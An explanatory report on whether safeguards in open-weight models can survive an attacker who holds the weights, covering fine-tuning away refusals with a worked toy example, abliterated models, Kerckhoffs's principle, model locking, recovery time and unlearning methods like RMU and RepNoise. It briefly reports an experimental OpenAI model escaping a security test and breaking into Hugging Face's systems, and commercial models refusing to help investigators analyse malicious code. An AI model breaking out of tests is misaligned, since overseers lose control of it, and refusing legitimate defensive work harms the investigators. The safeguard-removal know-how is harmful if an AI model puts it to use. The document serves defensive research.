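# Designing model safeguards that survive an adversary with full knowledge of the weights

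## What someone who holds the weights can do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and change. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Together with the model's architecture (the fixed plan of which numbers get multiplied and added), they determine everything the model computes. Developers usually add safeguards, which are any measures meant to keep people from using the model for a specified harm, such as writing malware or planning a biological attack. While the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can enforce those safeguards, monitor how well they work and repair them. Anyone else who has the weights can inspect and rewrite every number, including those that make up the safeguard. Whether any safeguard can hold under those conditions is an open research problem. Cryptographers have worked for more than a century under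 a similar assumption, called Kerckhoffs's principle, that the attacker knows the whole design except a key.

An attacker who has a model's weights and architecture can run and alter the model, and has little need for its training data or an account of it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a release open source only if it includes the training data and code. His timeline of open-weight models runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, through DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025, to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in August 2026. Few developers go as far as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source asks for.

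### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A toy model is enough to show the parts. Suppose it receives each request as two numbers: *a* is 1 if the request asks for instructions, *b* is 1 if the subject is hazardous, and otherwise each is 0. A first layer turns these into two new numbers:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)  and  h₂ = a

So h₁ equals 1 only when someone asks for instructions on a hazardous subject. A second layer combines the two into a refusal score:

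s = 3h₁ − h₂

The model refuses whenever the score s is above zero. A request for a bread recipe gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so s = −1 and the model answers. A request for instructions on a hazardous subject gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so s = 2 and the model refuses. The multipliers in these formulas, such as the 3, are the weights. The pair (h₁, h₂) is the model's representation of the request, which is the pattern of internal activity the model produces while processing it.

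Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Someone could fine-tune the toy model to answer the hazardous request by using that request as the only example, with a target score of −1. In this illustration, only the weight that is now 3, called *w*, changes. The score is *w* − 1, which misses the target by *w*, so the squared error is *w*², or 9. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes, is 2*w*, or 6. Because it is positive, lowering *w* lowers the error. The training program subtracts a tenth of the gradient from *w*, which brings it to 2.4, and repeats. After five such steps, *w* is about 0.98, the score is just below zero, and the model answers the hazardous request. The bread recipe still scores −1. For the hazardous request, h₁ still equals 1, so the model still detects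 the hazard but no longer refuses. Anyone with access to the weights could also have skipped the training and replaced the 3 with a 0.

Real models work the same way but are too large for anyone to read the weights off like this. Hugging Face's *Models*, the catalogue of the largest site for sharing AI models, lists one DeepSeek model with 763 billion weights. Nobody labels the internal numbers of such a model, and working out what they stand for is a research field of its own. Real models are also trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it to shape its behavior. In refusal training, the most common safeguard, they fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests.

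### Safeguards around a model and safeguards inside it

A customer of a hosted model never has access to the weights. They send text to the developer's computers and get a reply, so the developer can run other programs along the way. An input filter blocks dangerous requests, an output filter blocks dangerous replies, a monitoring system looks for suspicious patterns over weeks, and staff can close an account. None of these safeguards are in the weights, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Some developers publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, which helps honest users. But anyone who has the model can run it without the filter, so disabling the filter is trivial, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

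Other safeguards are built into the model. These include refusal training, unlearning (training a finished model to lose specified knowledge) and data filtering (removing documents on a hazardous subject before training starts). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control over deployment each one needs. Those that limit what a model can do or shape how it behaves need no such control after training. Filters and other controls on inputs and outputs, along with rules about who may use the model, need a developer to run it, so they stop applying once the weights are released.

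Only the safeguards inside the model are copied with it, and the holder can change them because they consist of weights. Refusal training in particular has been cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early result in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing.

The two situations overlap a little, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online service. The same review cites Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. But the company can screen the training data, withdraw the altered model or stop offering fine-tuning. Removing protections from a model with public weights is far cheaper, and nobody can undo it.

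### What a holder can do that a customer cannot

A customer sees only the model's replies, while someone who holds the weights can also see every weight and the representation at every layer. The holder can use these to compute gradients, which show how to change each weight or input to bring the output closer to the one they want. A customer has to guess which inputs will work. Some of what the holder learns may also apply to models they do not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, where monitoring makes the search harder.

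The holder can also tamper with the model, which covers any change to its weights or internal activity that removes a safeguard or adds a harmful ability. The second kind of change is easy to forget. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, notes that a holder can train a model on specialist material and make it more capable in a dangerous field than it was on release.

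How much a holder gains by removing refusals depends on the model. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with, so the estimate is near zero if either number is. They compared estimates before and after removing the safeguards from two families of models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, and found that the increase was greater in larger models. This is roughly what one would expect, since larger models have more knowledge and refusals had kept their estimates low. It also means that a safety test of the model as released becomes a worse guide to the risk as models improve. The measure is only a proxy, because accurate test answers and a willingness to comply are not enough to produce a working weapon.

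A holder can also retry without limit and unobserved. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts. That may be tolerable on a hosted service, because the provider can detect hundreds of failed attempts and close the attacker's account. On a private machine, the probability that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The attacker still has to recognise a success, which is easy when the output is a program they can run and much harder when it is a laboratory protocol.

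Finally, the holder can share the altered weights. Many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they only need to download the altered weights once one capable person has uploaded them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had delayed that release for extra safety testing.

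A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. If gpt-oss-120b had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but every existing copy would have kept working, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

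A closed model whose weights are stolen is in the same position as an openly released one. A thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers bypasses the filters, logs and account checks, and can read, edit and share the weights and retry failed attacks like any other holder. The developer can patch its hosted version, but this doesn't affect the stolen copy. The thief may lack the documentation that comes with a public release and may prefer to keep the copy secret, but neither protects the safeguard. Whether a safeguard survives when someone else holds the weights therefore also matters to companies that never intend to publish them.

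### How close and how common open-weight models are

This is urgent mainly because open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in early November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released. The measure counts only closed models that the public can use, so open-weight models are probably further behind what laboratories hold privately.

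Estimates of the lag for particular abilities are somewhat longer. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the general lag had averaged four months since January, but in October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months on the institute's own hacking tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

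Some of those abilities are already available in open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anthropic's own model first showed this ability five months earlier, and Anthropic judged it too risky for general release. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The paper comes from Anthropic, whose closed models compete with those of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

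Altered models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 3.2 million models in the site's catalogue, but the share understates the interest in them. When the catalogue stood at that total, three such models were among its top twenty trending entries. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but a month later Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available, some from the same maker. One cannot tell from a tag what people do with a model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a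 model into "an answering machine".

### What openness is good for

The case for open weights rests on the same freedoms. A hospital or a law firm can run a model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. Users can adapt it to a narrow task, pay only for the computing, and rely on it not to change or disappear when a supplier revises its products. AISI lists all of these as benefits. Mozilla gives examples from places that commercial suppliers tend to overlook. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

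Researchers outside the big companies can also scrutinize an open-weight model by examining its representations directly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Much of the evidence on whether safeguards survive tampering exists only because developers published weights that others could modify. There is also a political argument for open weights. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies and doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere.

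Hall also describes a case that shows a drawback of safeguards nobody can remove. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. They finished the job with a Chinese open-weight model. If that model had also had equally broad restrictions that were impossible to remove, it would have been no more useful to them. A permanent safeguard therefore has to be much more precise about what it blocks than one that the model's owner can relax on request.

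## Kerckhoffs's principle and a security standard for released weights

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher system should need no secrecy, so that an enemy can capture it without doing any harm. It comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, a January 1883 article in which Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that many officers could share indefinitely. The principle was one of three disputed requirements. The other two were that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, even if not in mathematical theory, and that the correspondents be able to memorise the key and change it at will. The remaining three were uncontroversial. The cipher had to work by telegraph, be portable, and be easy to use under strain.

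Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of everything a system needs except its key, such as tables, dictionaries or machines. His main objection was that such things leak. If every commander carries the codebook, the enemy may capture it in any battle, even if nobody betrays it. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake Mequinenza and Lerida. A key can be short enough to memorise, and changing it is far easier than reissuing an army's codebooks.

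Petitcolas (2023) concludes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and each should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement about changing keys. But a design can stay public permanently only if its users can replace the one secret part after a leak.

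Openness also lets people find the flaws. Kerckhoffs tells of an encrypted dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the officer in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to decipher it without the key, and the officer did so within hours. Kerckhoffs was stunned that professors recommended wartime ciphers that a fairly experienced codebreaker could break in under an hour, and he partly blamed the lack of serious work on codebreaking. He wanted the army to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

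In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon turned Kerckhoffs's principle into an assumption that can be used in calculations, namely that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He admitted that codebreakers often don't know which system they face, but he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out. Anything the enemy is unsure of can also count as part of the key. If a codebreaker can't tell which of three equally likely types of cipher produced a message, there are three times as many possibilities to consider, which is equivalent to adding less than two bits to the key. Likewise, a developer who hopes that nobody will notice how a safeguard works is relying on a very short key that can't be changed after release.

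### How cryptographers state security

A modern definition of security has three parts: what the attacker can see and do, how much computing the attacker can afford, and what counts as a win. In one standard version, the attacker already has some messages along with their encrypted forms. They then receive a new encrypted message, which they know to be one of two candidates, and have to say which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, writes the requirement as

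P = 1/2 + ξ(λ)

where P is the attacker's probability of success, λ is a measure of security such as the length of the key, and ξ is a negligible function. "Negligible" has an exact meaning here: as λ grows, ξ eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every other fraction of that form. The bar for winning is deliberately low. An attacker who can tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no", and can read nothing else, has still broken the cipher.

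Such definitions are achievable because lengthening a key adds far more work for an attacker than for the user. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would get through every 56-bit key, the length in the old US standard DES, in about 20 hours. For 128-bit keys it would need about 10¹⁹ years. AES, the usual choice today, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key means 40% more work for the user and 2¹²⁸ times more for an attacker who tries every key.

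Cryptographers say a cipher has *n* bits of security if the fastest attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. A long key doesn't guarantee high security, because there may be a faster attack than trying every key. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, about as many as an 88-bit key allows. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are enough to leave only one plausible solution, and Kerckhoffs solved such a cipher by hand, starting from the fact that E is the most common letter in French.

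Nobody can list every possible attack, so in practice cryptographers estimate a cipher's security in bits from the best known attack. As *GAUGE* (2026) points out, this gives only an upper limit on the cipher's true security, and the limit can drop whenever someone finds a better attack. For essentially every cipher in use, including AES, nobody has proved a lower limit anywhere near its claimed security.

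### Hardness as a bet

Cryptography therefore relies on assumptions that certain problems are hard, which people accept after many experts have tried and failed to solve those problems quickly. Two prominent assumptions of this kind turned out to be wrong in October 2026, although they came from the theory of algorithms and no common cipher depended on them.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two of *n* points in a network. The textbook methods take time proportional to *n*² for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP. Decades of work had improved on them only slightly, and many researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both, with exponents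 of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A simpler proof appeared within the month in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

The practical gain is tiny. With a billion numbers, *n*² is less than 2% larger than *n*^1.9992, even before counting the new method's overheads. Anyone relying on an unproved assumption should worry about how good the evidence had looked. Researchers had linked many other problems to these two by showing that a fast method for one would give a fast method for another. They mostly read the links as evidence that the whole group was hard. When one central problem turned out to have a faster algorithm, the same links produced faster algorithms for the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches without success.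 They call the result a great success for their field, because "the hypotheses were made to be tested". A neighbouring hypothesis, about how fast one can solve general logic puzzles, has not been refuted.

Claims that a model is hard to retrain have had a few years of scrutiny, compared with decades for 3SUM. Developers also have less room to recover if such a claim turns out to be false. When a cipher is broken, its users can protect future messages by switching to another, but an eavesdropper keeps whatever they already recorded. Released weights are like those recorded messages in that the developer can't recall them, so the safeguard has to hold for as long as the blocked ability is dangerous.

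### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

A released model has no key, and the attacker has everything that honest users need. Shannon treated the equivalent situation in cryptography, a cipher with only one possible key, as a degenerate case of his theory. Such a cipher provides no secrecy because the intended reader and the codebreaker have the same information. Developers may still keep some things secret, such as the training data or the random choices they made while building a safeguard. But the model runs without these secrets, so they protect it only if an attacker would need them to undo the safeguard with little effort. Some designs put a secret back by scrambling the program so that nobody can usefully read it, or by tying the model to a key or a special chip.

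An attacker who has a model's weights is also a legitimate user, and may ask the model to debug a program and later to write malware. Encryption, by contrast, protects a sender and a receiver from a separate eavesdropper. Copy protection is closer to the problem of safeguarding a model. A DVD player has to unscramble a film to show it, so every player contains a key that its owner can try to find. In 1999 programmers extracted the scheme from a software player and published a program that unscrambled discs. Film studios wanted customers to be able to watch a film but not copy it. A model safeguard likewise has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, because it can't keep the user out.

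The comparison with encryption is also imperfect because an ability is harder to define and contain than a message. If nobody can decrypt a message, there may be no other way to get the information in it, but a person or another model can relearn an ability from textbooks, papers and practice. Abilities also come in degrees. A definition of security for a cipher can count any advantage over guessing as a break, but nobody would call a biology safeguard broken because the model got one more question right. So a definition for safeguards has to name a level of ability. For example, it might use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to bioweapons, and count the safeguard as broken when an attacker raises the model's score to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. Finally, harmful and legitimate uses require overlapping abilities.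 Encryption can hide a whole message, but a model that has lost all of its virology knowledge is no use to a vaccine laboratory.

This changes what developers can claim for a safeguard, but it doesn't weaken the attacker, so Kerckhoffs's assumption still applies. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) distinguish ordinary users who accidentally strip out a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it from adversaries who mean to remove them and will use whatever works. A general claim of durability against such adversaries has to hold for every possible change to the weights, including fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights). Few developers could test that. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers describe the limited set of attacks they are defending against and claim nothing beyond it, and they cite the ratings of burglary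 safes as an example.

### Safes rated in minutes

A safe with a TL-15 rating has survived 15 minutes of attack with listed tools. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled people attack the safe with equipment such as grinding points, drills up to half an inch wide and devices that apply pressure. The clock runs only while a tool is working, and the attackers win if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches. They see the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand and have about 20 minutes to plan, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. Because the attackers know the design, the test follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Like a cryptographic definition, it specifies the attacker's access, a budget and a winning condition.

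The TL-15 rating also has a limit that a buyer could easily miss. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) lists TL-15 among the classes that cover attacks on the door and front face. The rating doesn't cover the back, so a burglar who cuts in there hasn't disproved it.

Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, admires the precision of these ratings but warns against reading them as guarantees. In his account, anyone can get into any safe eventually, and safes differ in how long that takes, what equipment it requires and what evidence it leaves. The best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, the US testing body, were for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. These times aren't lower bounds in the cryptographer's sense, because somebody may invent a better drill. They also don't predict real burglaries very well, because the testers work in excellent conditions. A government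 container rated for zero minutes of forced attack may take an hour to open in the field.

A fifteen-minute delay is useful if an alarm will bring someone within ten, but no one will interrupt a person who has a model on their own computer. Kerckhoffs addressed a similar argument about ciphers. Some authorities held that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He found this argument plausible but mistaken, because secrets often matter for more than a day, as when the commander of a besieged town writes to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has broken one dispatch, they can immediately read every other one encrypted with the same key.

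Both replies apply even more strongly to weights. A dangerous ability may stay dangerous for years, and one person who recovers it can give the altered copy to everybody, whereas a burglar who drills through a safe opens only that safe. Blaze notes that the makers of some of the best safes place glass plates at random inside the door, which trigger extra locks if a drill breaks them, so a burglar can't rely on a plan made for another safe of the same type. Copies of an open-weight model are identical, so an attack that works on one works on all of them.

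Safe ratings are still a good model for how to state a security claim. They specify the attacker's tools and effort, on the assumption that the attacker has seen the drawings. The units have to change, because the holder of a model is limited by money and computing power rather than by the minutes before the police arrive.

### Model locking

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026), supplies such a definition and cites Kerckhoffs as its basis. A developer applies a locking method, which may use private information *s*, to an ordinary trained model *f* to produce the published model *g*. The attacker has all the weights of *g* and knows the method, but doesn't know *s*. The attacker's computing budget is far too small to train a comparable model from scratch or to distill one, which means training a new model to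 imitate the outputs of *g*.

The definition turns on the cost of adapting a model. Let *T* be a task and *p* a level of performance on it. Write C(g → p) for the cost of the cheapest procedure that brings *g* up to level *p* on *T*. The attacker must actually be able to carry out the procedure. If it works only with the right settings and finding them takes 50 trial runs, those 50 runs are part of the cost. Sakamoto and colleagues measure it in GPU-hours, the time spent on the chips that do the training, since that is what an attacker pays for. A method then locks the model with factor κ (greater than 1) and tolerance ε if it meets two conditions:

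L(g) < L(f) + ε  for every measure of error L on ordinary tasks

C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)  for every task T and level p

The first condition rules out safeguards that work by ruining the model. The second requires any adaptation of the published model to cost at least κ times what it would have cost without the lock. If fine-tuning the original model for some purpose costs $200, and the cheapest way to get the same result from the locked model costs $20,000, then κ for that purpose is at most 100.

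As written, the second condition covers harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, so a clinic that wants to adapt the model to its own letters would also need κ times the resources. This does prevent an attacker from getting round the lock by disguising harmful training data as harmless. But a safeguard against a specified harm needs to make fine-tuning harder only for that harm, and ideally harmless fine-tuning would take no more resources than before.

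The ratio makes no sense for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge that the original model already had. Bringing the original up to level *p* costs nothing, so no finite κ can describe the safeguard. Evaluators can instead report the recovery cost itself, in dollars or GPU-hours, and compare it with the cost of teaching the same knowledge to a model that never had it.

With these adjustments, the standard for released weights requires the developer to name a harm, a level of ability that counts as recovery, and a family of attacks. A safeguard meets the standard if no attack in that family lets someone who has the weights and knows how the safeguard works reach that level for less than a stated cost, and if the model stays nearly as good as before at everything else. Where the unprotected model would also have needed training to reach that level, κ expresses the cost as a multiple of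 what that training would have cost.

### Recovery time over a family of attacks

The phrase "no attack in that family" is the demanding part. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make it exact for attacks that work by fine-tuning. In their notation θ stands for the released weights, and an attack A specifies which weights to train, by what training method, with what step size and with what random sampling of the data. The loss is the model's average error on the attacker's dataset, and the attacker succeeds when the expected loss has fallen to a threshold ε (a different quantity from the tolerance in the definition of locking). The recovery time τ(θ; A) is the number of updates this takes, or infinity if it never happens. For a whole family of attacks, the recovery time is the infimum, which for whole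 numbers of updates is simply the smallest:

τ(θ) = inf τ(θ; A), over all attacks A in the family

A developer who wants to certify a safeguard has to produce a number that is guaranteed never to exceed this infimum.

In the toy model from earlier, the recovery time depends heavily on which attacks the family includes. The squared error was *w*², and the refusals stopped once it fell below 1. An attacker who subtracted a tenth of the gradient at each update needed five updates to bring the weight *w* from 3 to below 1. Subtracting half the gradient takes *w* from 3 to 0 in a single update. If the family contains both attacks, the recovery time is one update, regardless of the slower attack.

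Suppose the developer rewrites the weights to slow the attacker down. It halves every number in the formula for h₁, the hazard signal, and doubles *w* to 6, so the model gives every request the same score as before. A change like this, which alters the weights but not the outputs, is called a reparameterization. With the original step size, each training update now shrinks *w* by 5% instead of 20%, and recovery takes 22 updates instead of five. An attacker who knows the trick can quickly undo this apparent fourfold improvement in tamper resistance, or rescale the weights in the other direction. If h₁ is twice its original size and *w* is 1.5, the outputs are still the same, and one update of the original step size is enough for recovery.

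A guarantee therefore has to hold for the version of the model that is fastest to retrain, among those the attacker can easily reach. Rosati and colleagues prove this for any guarantee based on a property that reparameterization leaves unchanged. The effect also occurs in real networks. After they removed a skill from a small language model, recovering it took 280 updates without reparameterization and 25 with it.

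The number of updates alone does not give the cost of recovery, however. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates that follow any preparation, such as rewriting the weights, and say that a claim about computing cost has to specify the preparation separately. One update may also cost far more on one model than on another. Converting recovery time to recovery cost, as Sakamoto and colleagues define it, requires multiplying the number of updates by the cost of each, then adding the cost of the preparation and all the failed trials.

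The recovery cost is a minimum over many attacks, so a successful attack puts only an upper bound on it. A failed attack rules out only that attack. If ten attacks fail, an eleventh may still succeed for $50. *GAUGE* describes the same asymmetry for ciphers. Any κ computed from the cheapest attack found so far may therefore be too high. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every attack in the family, and the wider the family, the harder that proof will be.

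### How high the factor can go

A cipher's designer can make an attack require as much computation as they like by choosing a longer key. Safeguards on weights can offer only limited protection, because an attacker with enough money can bypass them by training an equivalent model or distilling one from the published model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that these two options have roughly the same order of cost. They conclude that no defence can withstand an attacker with that budget, so their definition excludes such attackers.

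The ceiling is easy to work out. Take an invented model that costs $10 million to train and $200 to adapt to some harmful task when it has no safeguard. The most an attacker would ever have to pay is about $10 million, for a replacement without the lock. (Adapting the replacement adds another $200, which is too little to matter.) So

κ ≤ $10,000,000 / $200 = 50,000

This is just under 16 bits of security, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536, compared with about 128 bits for AES with its shortest key. The figures are comparable because both measure how much harder the attacker has to work than someone who faces no obstacle. For κ to reach 2¹²⁸, the cheapest attack on this model would have to cost about 7 × 10⁴⁰ dollars.

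Larger models don't help much, because each additional bit of security requires doubling the ratio of training cost to adaptation cost. A model that cost a thousand times more to train, or $10 billion, would gain only ten bits if adapting it still cost $200, and cryptographers can get the same gain by making a key ten binary digits longer. In practice, a larger model would probably also cost more to adapt, so the gain would be smaller.

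The ceiling will often be lower than the cost of training, because an attacker who wants one ability doesn't need to rebuild everything else the model can do. If it costs $50,000 to teach that ability to the locked model from specialist texts, κ is at most 250, or eight bits. If someone else has published an equally capable model without a safeguard, the attacker can adapt that one for about $200, and the lock adds nothing to the cost of doing harm. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that their own method of making fine-tuning expensive multiplied its cost by between 6.4 and 109 in their main test, or three to seven bits.

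Such a safeguard still has value. Sixteen bits would be far too few for a cipher, but a $10 million attack cost would stop nearly everyone who might want to misuse a model, if each of them had to pay it. For released weights, the dollar cost of an attack matters more than the number of bits, and that cost falls as computing gets cheaper.

The more serious problem is that attackers don't each have to pay. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that κ compares single adaptations, while attackers may cooperate: one can recover an unlocked model and pass it on to the others. The earlier lock with a factor of 100 raised the cost of an attack from $200 to $20,000. If a thousand people split that cost, each pays $20, a tenth of what it would cost one of them to adapt the unprotected model alone. In fact, most of them will pay nothing. The public's protection then depends on the cost to the most willing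 and able attacker who is prepared to share, and the average attacker's budget hardly matters.

### Questions for any safeguard

Anyone assessing a safeguard on released weights can start with four questions.

- What is secret? If the answer is "nothing", the safeguard depends entirely on the cost of undoing it. If something is secret, it matters who holds it, whether honest users need it to run the model, and whether the developer can replace it after a leak.
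- Which attacks does the claim cover? Resistance to fine-tuning on one dataset says little about other datasets, and nothing about someone who edits the weights directly or reparameterizes them first.
- What does recovery cost, and up to what level of ability? The figure should include preparation and failed trials, and it should be clear whether it comes from a proof or from the cheapest attack that anyone has tried.
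- Does one break serve everyone? For identical copies of public weights it does, unless the design makes each copy different or requires something that the person who broke it can't pass on.

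## Safeguards built into behaviour and internal representations

Most safeguards that developers train into a model have no secret part, because the published weights contain everything that safety fine-tuning changed. Refusal training changes only how the model replies to harmful requests. Representation-level safeguards also change how the model represents those requests, or the hazardous knowledge behind them, and are designed to leave the rest of the model unchanged.

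### Refusal training

The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model to make the refusals more likely. The training minimises

L = −average of log p(refusal | harmful request)

where p is the probability that the model produces the refusal after reading the request. With natural logarithms, a refusal with a probability of 10% contributes 2.3 to the average, and one with a probability of 90% contributes about 0.1. According to Qi and colleagues, developers often add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to people's judgements of its replies.

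This formula scores only the reply, so the training creates no pressure to remove the model's knowledge. Anyone with the weights can replace the refusals in the training data with compliant answers and minimise the same formula.

More refusal training doesn't protect a model against fine-tuning attacks. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 chat model on refusals to another 10,000 harmful questions, then attacked it by fine-tuning. The harmfulness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to about 0.75. Without the extra refusals, the same attacks raised it to between 0.47 and 0.74.

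### Unlearning that pushes representations toward noise

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge as well. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published both the test that includes WMDP-Bio and a method for lowering a model's score on it. An early version of the method, CUT, pushed the model's representations of hazardous text toward those of a novice. To find that direction, they compared the model's internal activity after a prompt calling it a novice with its activity after a prompt calling it an expert. The version that became standard, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction instead. It minimises

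L = average of ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α · average of ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the representation at one chosen layer, h₀ is what it was before unlearning, and ‖·‖ measures distance. The vector u is random and has length one, and c is a positive number that sets how far along u the target lies (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). The first term pulls the representations of all hazardous text toward that one meaningless point, the second keeps all other representations in place, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Dang, Pham and colleagues explain in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) that the model becomes less confident about each next word and its answers are wrong or nonsensical.

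In its first tests, CUT lowered a 34-billion-weight model's WMDP-Bio score from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 73% to 69%. The model also lost a good deal of its knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the right answers from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. But they had designed the method for hosted models, whose provider can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes them. RMU is still a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it as the only comparison method in its tests on larger models.

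Representation Noising, or RepNoise, is the method that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues designed for weights that an attacker already holds. It minimises

L = L(harmless text) + α · D(representations of harmful text, random noise) − β · L(harmful text)

The two L terms on the right are the model's ordinary errors in predicting text, and D measures how far the representations are from pure noise. Training therefore keeps the model good at harmless text, scrambles its representations of harmful text, and, because of the minus sign, makes it worse at predicting harmful text. RepNoise does this at every layer. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the defence almost disappears if the lower layers stay fixed during training, while fixing the upper layers makes hardly any difference.

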